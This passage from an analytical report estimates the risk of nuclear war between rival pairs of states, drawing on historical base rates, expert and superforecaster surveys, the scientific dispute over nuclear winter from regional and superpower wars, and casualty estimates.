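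Treating each pair separately also leaves out the ways one war might cause another. Hellman argues that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would create an international crisis and so raise the risk of war between the United States and either Russia or China.

### What eight decades without nuclear use can show

If the yearly chance of nuclear use since 1945 had been a constant *p*, the probability of 80 years without nuclear use would be (1 − *p*)^80. This falls below 5 percent when *p* is above 3.7 percent, so the record is good evidence against a constant risk of 4 percent a year or more. It is very weak evidence against a risk of 1 percent a year, which would give a 45 percent chance of the same record.

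The same calculation is less informative for newer rivalries, which have had less time to go wrong:

| Constant yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 77 quiet years (superpowers since 1949) | Chance of 28 quiet years (India and Pakistan since 1998) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 93 percent | 97 percent |
| 1 percent | 46 percent | 75 percent |
| 3 percent | 10 percent | 43 percent |
| 5 percent | 2 percent | 24 percent |
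| 10 percent | 0.03 percent | 5 percent |

At the usual 5 percent significance level, the record rules out a constant yearly risk above 3.8 percent for the superpowers, above about 10 percent for India and Pakistan, and above about 14 percent for the United States and North Korea. A yearly risk of 5 percent is therefore hard to reconcile with the superpowers' history but compatible with South Asia's. The South Asian record is too short to rule out a higher risk there than between the superpowers, but it does not show that the risk has been higher.

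Bayes's theorem gives another way to read the table. Suppose someone starts out thinking that a superpower risk of 0.1 percent a year and one of 1 percent are equally likely. Seventy-seven quiet years are about twice as probable under the lower figure (93 percent against 46), so that person should now favour it by two to one. That still leaves about a one in three chance that the risk is 1 percent a year.

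A constant yearly risk is a simplification. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably carried more than 10 percent of all the risk in the decades before and after it. If nearly all the danger comes during crises, it is better to measure risk per crisis than per year, but there have been far fewer crises than years. The ten wars and crises in the superpower tally rule out only a chance of nuclear use above 26 percent in each, and South Asia's six rule out only a chance above 39 percent.

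The lack of a superpower war is also weaker evidence of low risk than it looks, because of survivorship bias. Baum and colleagues point out that a large enough war would have killed most of the people who might now be studying it, so people who are alive to study the record would tend to find no such war even if the risk had been high.

If half of the possible histories since 1949 included a superpower war, and such a war left the world with 30 percent of the population it would otherwise have had, then 77 percent of the people alive at the end of all those histories would live in one without a war (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3)), although the chance of avoiding war was only 50 percent. Philosophers disagree about whether to correct for this effect and by how much. If a correction is right, it should be largest for the wars that would kill the most people. A war between India and Pakistan, or one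 in which North Korea used a few warheads, would probably leave most of the world's population alive, so the absence of such wars needs much less correction.

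## Expert and forecaster estimates for each rival pair

Models built from incidents depend on steps whose frequency nobody can count, such as a president firing after a false alarm. Researchers can instead ask informed people to judge the whole risk. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of this kind. The researchers worked for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, and the Open Nuclear Network, which tries to reduce nuclear risks. They questioned 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The median participant spent nine hours on two surveys between March and August 2024.

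For the main question, participants estimated the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, a century after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A nuclear catastrophe was defined as nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within five years.

### The chance of a catastrophe by 2045

The median expert answered 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent. Williams and colleagues also asked 401 members of the American public, whose median answer was 10 percent.

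These answers are easier to compare with other estimates as annualised probabilities. A total chance *P* over *t* years corresponds to a constant yearly chance of 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*t*). From 2024 to 2045 is 21 years, which gives:

- for the experts, 1 − 0.95^(1/21) = 0.0024, or 0.24 percent a year
- for the superforecasters, 1 − 0.99^(1/21) = 0.0005, or 0.05 percent a year

Both figures are well below Hellman's rough estimate of 1 percent a year for a major nuclear war.

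Some other accounts of the same study give slightly different numbers. Philip Tetlock, one of the researchers, puts the experts' median at 4.5 percent in Marginal Revolution's *New report on nuclear risk* (2024). Persbo (2024), in *Atomic Horizons*, reports an interim figure of 0.092 percent a year for both groups together, or about 2 percent by 2045. Persbo converts this to a one in 20 chance by 2100, but the annual figure implies closer to one in 15. Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025) covers an article version of the study, which keeps the medians of 5 and 1 percent.

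These differences are much smaller than the disagreement among participants. A quarter of the experts answered 1 percent or less, and a quarter answered 18.5 percent or more. The choice of the median matters because an average gives more weight to the most pessimistic answers. With answers spread this widely, the experts' average must be at least 6 percent. The middle half of the superforecasters ranged from 0.15 to 2.3 percent.

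Participants with high forecasts pointed to current conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decline of arms control. Those with low forecasts stressed that nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945 and that most leaders want to survive. Some also thought that killing 10 million people would take an extensive attack on major cities, which they considered unlikely even in a nuclear war.

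### How the risk divides between five pairs

Participants then assumed that a catastrophe had happened and divided 100 percent among its possible main causes. The choices were Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the Korean Peninsula, India and Pakistan, Israel and Iran, and any other cause. On average, they gave the largest share to Russia and NATO, but Williams and colleagues describe the risk as spread relatively evenly across all five pairs.

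If the risk were split evenly among the five pairs, with none in the last category, each pair would have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2045, based on the experts' total of 5 percent. The two pairs of major powers would account for 40 percent of the risk, and India–Pakistan and Israel–Iran would together account for another 40 percent. The remaining 20 percent, from Korea, would determine whether the old or the new nuclear states accounted for more of the risk. The experts' actual answers lean towards Russia and NATO, which raises the superpowers' share a little, but the result still depends heavily on whether a Korean war is attributed to the old or the new nuclear states.

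The estimated risk is split evenly among the five pairs, but most of it involves American forces or American commitments to defend allies. The United States belongs to three of the pairs, directly in the case of China and through its alliances in Europe and Korea. It has also fought Iran since the survey, which could count as a fourth.

The 10-million threshold also makes the pairs look more alike than they are, because it gives no extra weight to the much larger wars that Russia and the United States could fight. Williams and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate which policies offer the best value, because much of the benefit may come from preventing wars that are less likely but much larger.

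Combining several kinds of estimate, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated the yearly chance of any nuclear war at 1.1 percent and of one between the United States and Russia at 0.38 percent, about a third of the total. This share fits the survey's ranking, though the estimates cover nuclear wars of every size.

Williams and colleagues compared regional specialists' estimates with those of other experts for four of the pairs and found a significant difference only for Korea. The median Korea specialist gave the peninsula a 28 percent share, compared with 20 percent from other experts. The specialists may know something that the others do not, or they may overestimate the danger because they spend more time thinking about a Korean war.

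### Events that would change the forecasts

Participants also estimated the chance of various events by 2030 and how much each would change their forecast of a catastrophe by 2045. In the table, "conflict" means a conflict with more than 500 deaths in a calendar year. The figures are medians, except those in the last column, which are rough calculations from the experts' answers.

| Event by 2030 | Experts' chance | Experts multiply risk by | Superforecasters' chance | Superforecasters multiply risk by | Fall in experts' risk if ruled out |
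|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Russia conflict | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 | 11% |
| Russia in conflict with another NATO state | 10% | 3.0 | 5.5% | 1.9 | 22% |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 | 43% |
| US–China conflict | 10% | 1.8 | 6% | 2.0 | 9% |
| US–North Korea conflict | 4% | 1.7 | 2% | 2.0 | 3% |
| North Korea–South Korea conflict | 8% | 1.6 | 3.3% | 1.4 | 5% |
| India–Pakistan conflict | 20% | 1.4 | 6.5% | 1.0 | 10% |
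| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 | 30% | 1.2 | 17% |
| Another state acquires them | 1% | 1.3 | 5% | 1.2 | Under 1% |
| A non-state group acquires them | 1% | 2.0 | 0.3% | 1.8 | 1% |

A conflict between the United States and Russia would triple the experts' forecast of catastrophic risk, while one between India and Pakistan would raise it by only 40 percent. But the experts thought a conflict between India and Pakistan was four times as likely, so ruling out either conflict would lower the risk by about the same amount. If an event has probability *q* and multiplies the risk by *m*, ruling it out would leave (1 − *qm*)/(1 − *q*) of the original risk. For India and Pakistan, that is (1 − 0.2 × 1.4)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.9, a fall of 10 percent. For the United States and Russia, the fall is 11 percent.

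On this measure a Chinese invasion of Taiwan matters most, followed by a Russian conflict with a smaller NATO member and an Iranian bomb. Either of the first two could draw in the United States in support of a weaker partner. The falls in the last column cannot be added together because they overlap. An invasion of Taiwan, for example, might well lead to a conflict between China and the United States. The calculation also combines medians from different groups of people, and only 36 experts estimated how an invasion of Taiwan would change the risk.

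The multipliers also don't measure cause and effect. Participants said how their forecast would change if they learned that an event was going to happen, and they might infer other things about the world from that news. An Iranian nuclear weapon, for example, would suggest that diplomacy and bombing had both failed.

The superforecasters expected more proliferation than the experts but less fighting in every pair. They also thought proliferation mattered less. An Iranian bomb would raise their median forecast by 20 percent, compared with 50 percent for the experts, and an Indian-Pakistani conflict would not change it at all. Anyone who trusts the superforecasters therefore has less reason to worry, both about new nuclear states and overall.

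Neither group's median estimate would change after a terrorist attack in India that India blamed on Pakistan, although such attacks have started most of the crises between the two countries since 1998. This may be because participants already expected such attacks, or because they thought India and Pakistan knew how to stop in time.

Participants answered similar questions about three kinds of nuclear detonation outside a test. An accidental detonation would leave the median forecasts of both experts and superforecasters unchanged, and about 15 percent of participants would lower their forecasts because the shock might push governments to improve safety. A detonation by a state that wrongly believed it was under attack would triple both medians. A deliberate detonation would multiply the experts' median by 4 and the superforecasters' by 6.7.

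The experts put the chance of mistaken use of nuclear weapons by 2030 at 1.3 percent and the chance of deliberate use at 1 percent. The superforecasters put them at 0.1 and 0.5 percent. The chance of mistaken use matters when comparing old and new nuclear states because war by false alarm is mainly a Russian and American danger.

Williams and colleagues asked experts about remedies, and the two favourites applied to old and new nuclear states alike. The median expert thought that a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by 25 percent, and that reviews by each state of how its own systems could cause an accidental or mistaken launch would cut it by 20 percent. The median estimate for a successor to New START was also 20 percent, but only 25 experts considered that policy.

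### Earlier surveys

Williams and colleagues compare their results with earlier surveys, which asked about different events:

| Year and respondents | Event | Median | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, 11 nuclear experts | Use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 1997, 23 non-experts | Use in combat by 2047 | 30% | 0.71% |
| 2005, 79 non-proliferation and security experts | Nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
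| 2015, 50 security experts | Nuclear war deadlier than the Second World War | 5% or 6.8% | 0.2% or 0.45% |
| 2022, 12 experts | Death of a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| 2022, 88 superforecasters | Death of a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| 2024, 110 experts | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
| 2024, 41 superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |

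The 2015 survey has two figures because Williams and colleagues give its result as 5 percent over 25 years in one place and 6.8 percent by 2030 in another.

The highest yearly figure comes from a survey that Senator Richard Lugar commissioned in 2005, a year after Allison's warning about nuclear terrorism. It covers any nuclear attack, not only war between states. The lack of an attack since then is only weak evidence against the forecast, because at that yearly rate the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been about 63 percent.

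The experts' estimates are broadly consistent, falling as the event gets worse, but the superforecasters' are not. Superforecasters in 2022 gave a war that kills a tenth of humanity a slightly higher yearly chance than those in 2024 gave a war that kills more than 10 million people. The first cannot be likelier, because any war that kills a tenth of humanity also kills more than 10 million people. The two groups were not identical, and the 2022 group answered within months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Still, a difference of a few hundredths of a percentage point a year is probably too small for even skilled forecasters to judge.

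Public opinion has moved much faster. In February 2022, 34 percent of Americans in a YouGov poll thought a nuclear war within ten years was very or fairly likely. Two years later, 67 percent said the same in another online survey. It is hard to know what probability respondents had in mind. In a 2018 study, readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 percent. In 1961 the US military chiefs gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a 30 percent chance of success, but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took as good odds.

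### A forecast for the United States and China

Hu and colleagues asked 20 specialists and trained forecasters to estimate the chance of any nuclear exchange between the United States and China before 2030. The geometric mean of their estimates, which limits the effect of a few very high ones, was 1.3 percent.

The group picked the deployment of American nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific region as the most important step towards nuclear war. Their estimate of the chance of such a war rose to 3.4 percent with a deployment and fell to 1.1 percent without one. They then estimated how likely various crises were to lead to a deployment. They gave an 11 percent chance of a large-scale military attempt on Taiwan by 2030, and a 36 percent chance that such an attempt would succeed. If China took control, they thought there would be a 38 percent chance of a deployment and a 2 percent chance of a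 nuclear exchange.

The last number shows a weakness in the model. It is a weighted average of the two earlier figures, 0.38 × 3.4 + 0.62 × 1.1 = 2.0, so Taiwan affects the result only through the deployment. If China conquered Taiwan and the United States sent no nuclear weapons to the region, the model would put the chance of a nuclear exchange at 1.1 percent, lower than its estimate when no one knows whether there will be a war. This is hard to believe, since American and Chinese forces might be fighting each other. Hu and colleagues say they deliberately modelled a single route to war, and that their figures are better for comparing risk factors than for estimating the risk. But a model with only one route cannot show whether that route is the most important.

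They also cite the 1 percent from the 2024 survey as support for their own 1.3 percent, but the two estimates measure different things. The superforecasters' 1 percent is the chance of a nuclear catastrophe between any pair of states by 2045, while the 1.3 percent is the chance of any nuclear exchange between the United States and China over roughly five years. The 1.3 percent works out to about 0.26 percent a year, five times the superforecasters' annual rate. Both estimates could be right if most exchanges between the United States and China would kill fewer than 10 million people, but their similarity is a coincidence.

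### Forecasting within a crisis

Long-range surveys combine judgements about how often crises will happen and how likely each is to lead to nuclear use. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, tried to isolate the second. Their 2024 pilot study used invented crises set in 2029, in which the United States faced China, North Korea or Russia. All participants received the same scenarios and assumptions about each country's forces and policies.

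This approach can show where people disagree about escalation, but it does not resolve the disagreement, and it leaves out India and Pakistan, the pair with the most recent crises. The Carnegie Endowment researchers describe an earlier example of such disagreement. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear attack on London in the next month, and their answers ranged from one in 5,000 to one in 20 billion. At a constant rate, the second figure implies an average wait of more than a billion years, and nobody could know that about the behaviour of a government at war.

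### Who answered, and whether they are any good at this

Williams and colleagues wrote to 514 experts and advertised through professional networks. Of the 239 people who registered, 171 had enough experience and 110 finished the first survey. A quarter of those 110 were born in the United States and 15 percent in Pakistan. Very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, so the survey includes little direct experience of Russia, China, the two Koreas, Israel or Iran. Most worked at universities and think tanks, and few had served in government. About half chose Russia and NATO as their specialism, from a list that did not include Israel and Iran.

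The direction of any bias is unclear. People who fear nuclear war may be more likely to make a career of studying it, which would push the experts' forecasts up. Participants with government ties tended to give lower forecasts and those in advocacy groups higher ones, but the samples were too small to rule out chance. The forecasts are also out of date, because participants made them before India and Pakistan bombed each other's air bases, before the attacks on Iran, and before New START expired.

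Superforecasters have a better record on political questions in general, but most of the evidence covers forecasts of one to six months. In a 2022 article for CNN, Scoblic and Mandel explain that good forecasters often start from how frequently something has happened before, and there has never been a nuclear war. Forecasters who judge elections and ceasefires well may not judge the risk of nuclear war as well. The professional forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* had each answered hundreds of questions before they estimated the chance of a US–Russian nuclear war in 2022, but none of those questions could have tested their forecasts against an actual nuclear war.

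Because nobody can score a forecast for 2045 yet, Williams and colleagues asked participants to predict the median expert's answers. People who do this well are sometimes also more accurate about real events. The third of experts who were worst at predicting the median forecast of catastrophe gave a median forecast of 25 percent themselves, compared with 2 percent for the best third. The pessimists may have poor judgement, but people also tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone far from the median would do badly on this test even if they were right. On questions about events up to 2030, the pattern reversed, and the experts who predicted their colleagues best gave higher forecasts of catastrophe.

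The experts' median answers are also not very consistent with each other. They gave a 1 percent chance of deliberate use by 2030 and a 1.3 percent chance of mistaken use. If those rates continued, the chance of either by 2045 would be about 8 percent. More than half of such cases would have to become catastrophes to produce the experts' total of 5 percent, yet their direct answers implied that only 15 to 20 percent would. They may expect the danger to grow after 2030, and medians from a divided group need not agree. But a calculation that combines several of these medians could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

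Even in 2045 the outcome may not show which group was right. A catastrophe would be strong evidence for the experts' estimate, but both groups think it far more likely that there will be none. The superforecasters give that outcome a 99 percent chance and the experts 95 percent, so it would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.04 to 1.

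## Climate models and the dispute over nuclear winter

A nuclear war could also kill people in countries that took no part in it. Smoke from burning cities might block enough sunlight to cool the planet for years, an effect called nuclear winter, and ruin harvests far from the fighting. Climate scientists broadly agree that a large amount of soot high in the atmosphere would do this, but they disagree about how much soot a given war would put there.

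The disagreement affects how the risk from new nuclear states compares with the risk from old ones. If about 100 small weapons are enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe, India and Pakistan could cause one on their own. If it takes many times that number, this danger comes almost entirely from the United States and Russia.

### From an explosion to a colder climate

The flash of heat from a nuclear explosion ignites paper, cloth and wood kilometres away. The blast wave then starts more fires by breaking gas lines and damaging equipment, though it can also put out flames or bury fuel under rubble. If enough fires burn at once, they may merge into a firestorm, a mass fire whose rising column of hot air pulls in wind from every side. Firestorms burn nearly everything inside them and can send smoke very high.

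Black carbon, or soot, is the part of the smoke that matters most for the climate, because it absorbs sunlight. Researchers measure it in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes. Rain removes soot from the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, within days or weeks, but soot can last for years in the stratosphere above, where there is almost no rain. The boundary between the two layers is about 11 kilometres up at the latitude of Hamburg but 16 to 19 kilometres up over India and Pakistan, so smoke has to rise further there to reach the stratosphere. Soot that stops below the boundary may still reach the stratosphere, because sunlight warms the soot and the air around it, causing them to rise.

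The National Academies estimate the soot from a fire with a simple product:

soot = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of fuel burned × soot per kilogram of fuel

The table applies this to 100 bombs of 15 kilotons each, about the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, assuming that each burns 13 square kilometres. An added final step accounts for the soot that rain removes as the smoke rises.

| Link | Higher case | Lower case |
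|---|---|---|
| Area burned | 1,300 km² | 1,300 km² |
| Fuel per square metre | 250 kg | 125 kg |
| Share of fuel burned | 100% | 50% |
| Soot per kilogram of fuel | 20 g | 7.7 g |
| Share of soot that escapes the rain | 80% | 40% |
| Soot that stays up | 5.2 Tg | 0.25 Tg |

No single link changes by more than a factor of 2.6, but the total changes by a factor of about 20. The real uncertainty is wider. By one estimate, American cities hold only 14 to 21 kilograms of fuel per square metre, and using 20 kilograms in the higher case would cut the result to about 0.4 Tg.

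### From superpower war to regional war

Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to the smoke from nuclear fires in 1982. A year later Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan published the study known by their initials, TTAPS, which modelled wars between the United States and the Soviet Union. In its main case, a war of 5,000 megatons, land temperatures fell to about −20 °C. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) describes how more realistic models followed within a few years. Some produced much milder cooling, though a large superpower war still looked disastrous. Research nearly stopped after the Cold War and revived in 2007, when several of the original scientists studied a possible war between India and Pakistan. By then, models could simulate smoke rising into the stratosphere, which made the simulated cooling last longer than in the 1980s studies.

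Alan Robock of Rutgers University and his colleagues published the first climate-model results for a regional war in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007). They assumed that India and Pakistan each exploded 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs over the other's cities and that the fires put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper troposphere. In their model, the planet was 1.25 °C cooler for three to four years.

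In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014), Mills, Toon and colleagues at Rutgers, the University of Colorado and the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) repeated the exercise with a fuller model that included the deep ocean, sea ice and ozone chemistry. They placed 5 Tg of soot between about 9 and 13.5 kilometres above India and Pakistan and ran the model for 26 years, with and without the soot.

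Rain removed about 28 percent of the soot in the first few months. Sunlight lifted much of the rest, some of it to 50 kilometres or more within a month. After that it cleared slowly, with roughly exp(−*t*/8.7) of it left after *t* years, or 32 percent after ten years. Particles from a typical volcanic eruption fall to about that share in one year. Average surface temperatures fell by 1.1 °C in the first year and by 1.6 °C at their lowest, about five years in. Some cooling lasted more than 25 years, because the ocean had lost heat and sea ice had spread. The heated stratosphere also lost 20 to 50 percent of its ozone over populated areas, which would let in more ultraviolet light.

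Mills and colleagues provide strong evidence about what 5 Tg of soot would do at that height, but they did not simulate the fires, so their work provides no independent evidence that a war would put that much soot there.

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke, then fed the result into a climate model. The 100 simulated fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, but the vast majority never rose above 12 kilometres. The effect on global temperature was small and disappeared within five years.

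The two groups used the same climate model. When Reisner and colleagues started it with 5 Tg of soot at 9 to 13 kilometres, they got cooling similar to that in the earlier work. The groups therefore agree on how the climate responds once soot reaches that height, but disagree about how cities burn and how high their smoke rises.

### How much would burn

The estimates differ most in the amount of fuel. The higher ones start from 11 tonnes of burnable material per person in rich countries, halve it for South Asia and multiply by population density. At 45,000 people per square kilometre, that gives about 250 kilograms per square metre. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, reports a range of 126 to 945 kilograms for the 50 main urban targets.

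Reisner's group did not want to model an attack on a foreign city, so they modelled one on a suburb of Atlanta. Robock and two colleagues objected in 2019 that the suburb had only about 9 kilograms of fuel per square metre on average, and 1.4 in the area around the explosion. Every Indian or Pakistani target in the earlier studies had at least ten times as much fuel.

Robock is right that a leafy American suburb is a poor stand-in for Karachi or Mumbai, but the higher figures also look doubtful. A survey of 35 residential buildings in the Indian city of Kanpur in the early 1990s, which the National Academies cite, found an average of 30 kilograms of burnable material per square metre of floor. At that density, someone with 10 square metres of living space would have about 300 kilograms at home. The other five tonnes or so would have to come from workplaces, shops, warehouses, vehicles and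 fuel stores. That may be possible in an industrial district, but it seems high as an average for whole cities.

A city also needs a lot of fuel to sustain a firestorm. The usual conditions, drawn from the Second World War, are:

- at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre
- half the buildings on fire at the same time
- a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometres
- wind below 3.6 metres per second.

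These are rough guides. The fuel threshold comes from an estimate for Hiroshima, which had the lowest fuel density of the main wartime firestorms, so it may not be the true minimum. Hamburg had around 150 kilograms of fuel per square metre. Nagasaki had no firestorm, probably because of its hills.

In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), Reisner's group conceded that their simulated fire had not become a firestorm. They argued that a firestorm was unlikely in India or Pakistan because concrete buildings would collapse into rubble that smothered the flames. They also ran the model with more fuel. According to Hess, raising the load from about 10 to 40 kilograms per square metre doubled the soot, and raising it to 720 increased the soot only sixfold, because the fire ran short of oxygen. If real fires behave like this, assuming that a fixed share of the fuel burns, as in the table above,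 greatly overstates the soot from the densest districts.

The soot totals of 3.7 and 5 Tg are similar, but they also come from different assumptions about how much soot burning fuel produces. Reisner's group assumed that all the carbon in the burned fuel became soot, to ensure an upper limit. The National Academies treat this as 1,000 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel, compared with the 20 grams that Toon and colleagues used in a 2019 study. At 20 grams, the 3.7 Tg would fall to about 0.07 Tg, and even the run with 720 kilograms of fuel per square metre would produce less than 0.5 Tg.

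Twenty grams may itself be too high, since it is 2.6 times the average for burning buildings and about 40 times the average for forest fires. But oil burning on the sea after the *Deepwater Horizon* spill produced 39 to 53 grams, so a city with large stores of fuel and plastics could exceed the average for buildings.

Robock's group reasonably objects to the low soot totals because the Los Alamos simulation covered only 40 minutes. The fire in Hamburg burned for five or six hours and peaked two to three hours after the bombing. Reisner's group replied that paper and other thin fuels burn early and produce most of the soot that can reach great heights. Given the wartime fires, that is hard to accept for a true firestorm, though it may be right for a fire choked by rubble.

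### How high the smoke would rise

The Los Alamos simulation also left out moisture. As a plume rises and cools, water vapour in it condenses and releases heat, which makes the plume rise further. Thunderstorms get most of their height this way. Large wildfires can create similar clouds, called pyrocumulonimbus.

Without this extra heat, even a very intense city fire seems too weak to lift smoke into the stratosphere over the tropics. A dry plume would have to be at least 60 °C warmer than the surrounding air at a height of one kilometre to get there, but simulated firestorms are only about 20 to 30 °C warmer. One simulation used the temperature profile from the Los Alamos study and a fire of about the same strength. The smoke levelled off at around 5 kilometres in dry air, but at 70 percent relative humidity it rose to 12 kilometres, the bottom of the stratosphere in that profile.

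Leaving out moisture therefore understates how high the smoke would go, which is the most serious known flaw in the Los Alamos result. That flaw alone does not show that the 5 Tg estimate is right, because the moist simulation treated smoke as an inert tracer and left out the ways rain removes soot. It also started from an assumed amount of heat, so it cannot show how much fuel would burn. Reisner and colleagues accept that moisture needs more research, but point out that the clouds that lift soot can also wash it out.

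A third study suggests that the cooling depends on the target. Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the other main American weapons design laboratory, modelled the same 100-bomb war in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). They simulated individual plumes and fed the soot into a climate model. ZME Science reports that simulated fires in dense urban areas cooled the planet by about 1 to 1.5 °C, while suburban fires had little or no effect. Scouras and colleagues add that the climate changes did not last as long as those in the 2014 study by Mills and colleagues.

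Recent wildfire research supports the idea that smoke can rise very high, but it complicates the role of water. Smoke from the Australian fires of 2019–20 reached altitudes of up to 16 kilometres. KIT's *Uncovering the Drivers of Extreme Wildfire Plume Heights*, which describes a 2025 study by Muth and colleagues, attributes this to interactions between the fire and the atmosphere and to sunlight warming the smoke. Their simulation included the heat and moisture that the fires released. But *High-resolution simulations unravel intensification mechanisms of pyrocumulonimbus clouds* (2025) finds that moisture in the fuel weakens a fire instead of feeding its cloud. If both are right, humid air around a city may matter more than how damp its contents are.

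Plume height may also change abruptly with a fire's strength. In simulations of extreme wildfires, deep clouds form when the fire releases more than about 50 kilowatts of heat per square metre. The wartime firestorms are estimated at about 20 kilowatts per square metre in Hiroshima and 70 in Hamburg, and the Los Alamos fire at about 40. The wildfire threshold may not apply to cities, since Hiroshima's smoke rose high despite its low estimate. If cities have their own threshold, the result depends on how many of the 100 fires exceed it, so the average fire is a poor guide.

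The evidence suggests that 5 Tg of soot is closer to an upper limit for 100 small bombs than to a best guess. To reach it, nearly every target city would need dense fuel that burns almost completely, a high soot yield and a strong plume. But the Los Alamos result doesn't prove that a regional war is safe for the climate, since the model included neither a dense city nor the moisture that lifts smoke.

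### Larger wars

India and Pakistan could fight a larger war than the 100-bomb war in these studies, which is the most disputed regional case. In 2019 Toon and colleagues modelled 250 warheads, 100 Indian and 150 Pakistani, with a combined yield of up to 25 megatons, nearly 17 times that of the smaller war. According to Hess, they estimated 16 to 36 Tg of soot. The same doubts about fuel and firestorms apply, but even a quarter of this amount would be 4 to 9 Tg. However, 250 warheads would be more than two-thirds of the two countries' combined stocks.

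For a war between the United States and Russia, Hess cites a 2019 estimate of up to 150 to 180 Tg. A figure this large depends on some 4,400 explosions over urban targets, more than twice the 2,000 warheads in the largest scenario that the National Academies proposed. Many warheads would hit silos and bases outside cities, and several might hit the same target, leaving less fuel for each to ignite. Bigger weapons do not guarantee firestorms either. Reisner said in 2019 that recent simulations of a 100-kiloton explosion had not produced one over Los Angeles or Chicago.

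Still, the comparison between the two kinds of war is more reliable than either estimate. If these calculations overestimate soot tenfold, the 100-bomb war would produce 0.5 Tg and the superpower war about 15 Tg. The effect of the first might be hard to distinguish from ordinary variations in the weather, but the second is three times the amount that cooled the planet by 1.6 °C in the 2014 study. A superpower war could therefore threaten the world's climate even on fairly sceptical assumptions, while a war with 100 small bombs could do so only on pessimistic ones.

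### The National Academies' review

Congress asked for an independent review in 2021, and the National Academies published it in June 2025. The committee ran no models of its own and did not give a predicted outcome for any of its four scenarios, which range from one warhead to 2,000. It excluded radioactive fallout because Congress had not asked about it.

The committee did not say which camp was right. It concluded that knowledge of the climate system is relatively robust, that knowledge of fires and emissions is much weaker, and that uncertainty grows at each link in the causal chain. But some of its technical comments count against particular studies. The committee thought it unlikely that every explosion would cause a mass fire, an assumption behind many of the high estimates. It also wanted future plume models to include moisture, clouds and the removal of soot by rain, which the Los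 Alamos simulation left out.

The committee's main recommendation is a set of model intercomparison projects, in which several groups run their models on the same inputs. Climate scientists already do this for global warming. For nuclear winter, it would show whether two groups disagree because of their models or because they simulated fires in different cities. These projects would not replace better data, so the committee also wants surveys of what modern cities contain and measurements of what they give off when they burn.

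The review also updates the scenarios. The last comparable American study, in 1985, assumed 25,100 explosions, about twice the number of warheads in the world today.

### Do the scientists' employers explain the split?

In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) argues that views on nuclear winter have long followed institutional interests. Scientists at universities and civilian laboratories have mostly found severe effects, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly played them down. The dispute matters partly for strategy, because if burning an enemy's cities would ruin the attacker's own harvests, even a successful first strike would be a disaster for the country that launched it. Ross thinks the weapons laboratories benefit from a policy that keeps a first strike possible, and complains that their scientists do not collaborate with the civilian researchers.

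The pattern is real, but Livermore is an exception. It also designs nuclear weapons, yet its 2020 study found substantial cooling from fires in dense cities. The civilian researchers also have political views. Mills and colleagues end their summary by saying their results should motivate the elimination of nuclear weapons. Ross accepts that neither side has been politically neutral and that criticism of the civilian scientists is often legitimate.

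A group's interests can explain why it chose to model a suburb or assumed a firestorm in every city, but they are not evidence of which choice is closer to the truth. Each group's most doubtful assumptions happen to favour the result expected of it, which is a good reason to want a study by people with less at stake.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. Its report, due in 2027, will cover physical and social effects at local, regional and planetary scales, and will be the first UN study of the subject since 1988. Ross notes that China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the panel, and that the United States abstained.

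## Deaths from a regional and from a superpower war

A nuclear explosion over a city kills people within days or weeks through blast, heat and radiation. Estimates of later deaths from famine are much larger and much less certain.

### Direct deaths

*Rapidly expanding nuclear arsenals in Pakistan and India* (Toon, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) estimates the deaths from a war between the two countries. It assumes that each side would hit the most densely populated urban targets first, and it bases the chance of dying at each distance from an explosion on data from Hiroshima. Fifty 15-kiloton bombs on each country would kill 27 million people. In a larger war, 250 warheads on urban targets would kill about 50 million people at 15 kilotons each, almost 100 million at 50 kilotons and about 125 million at 100.

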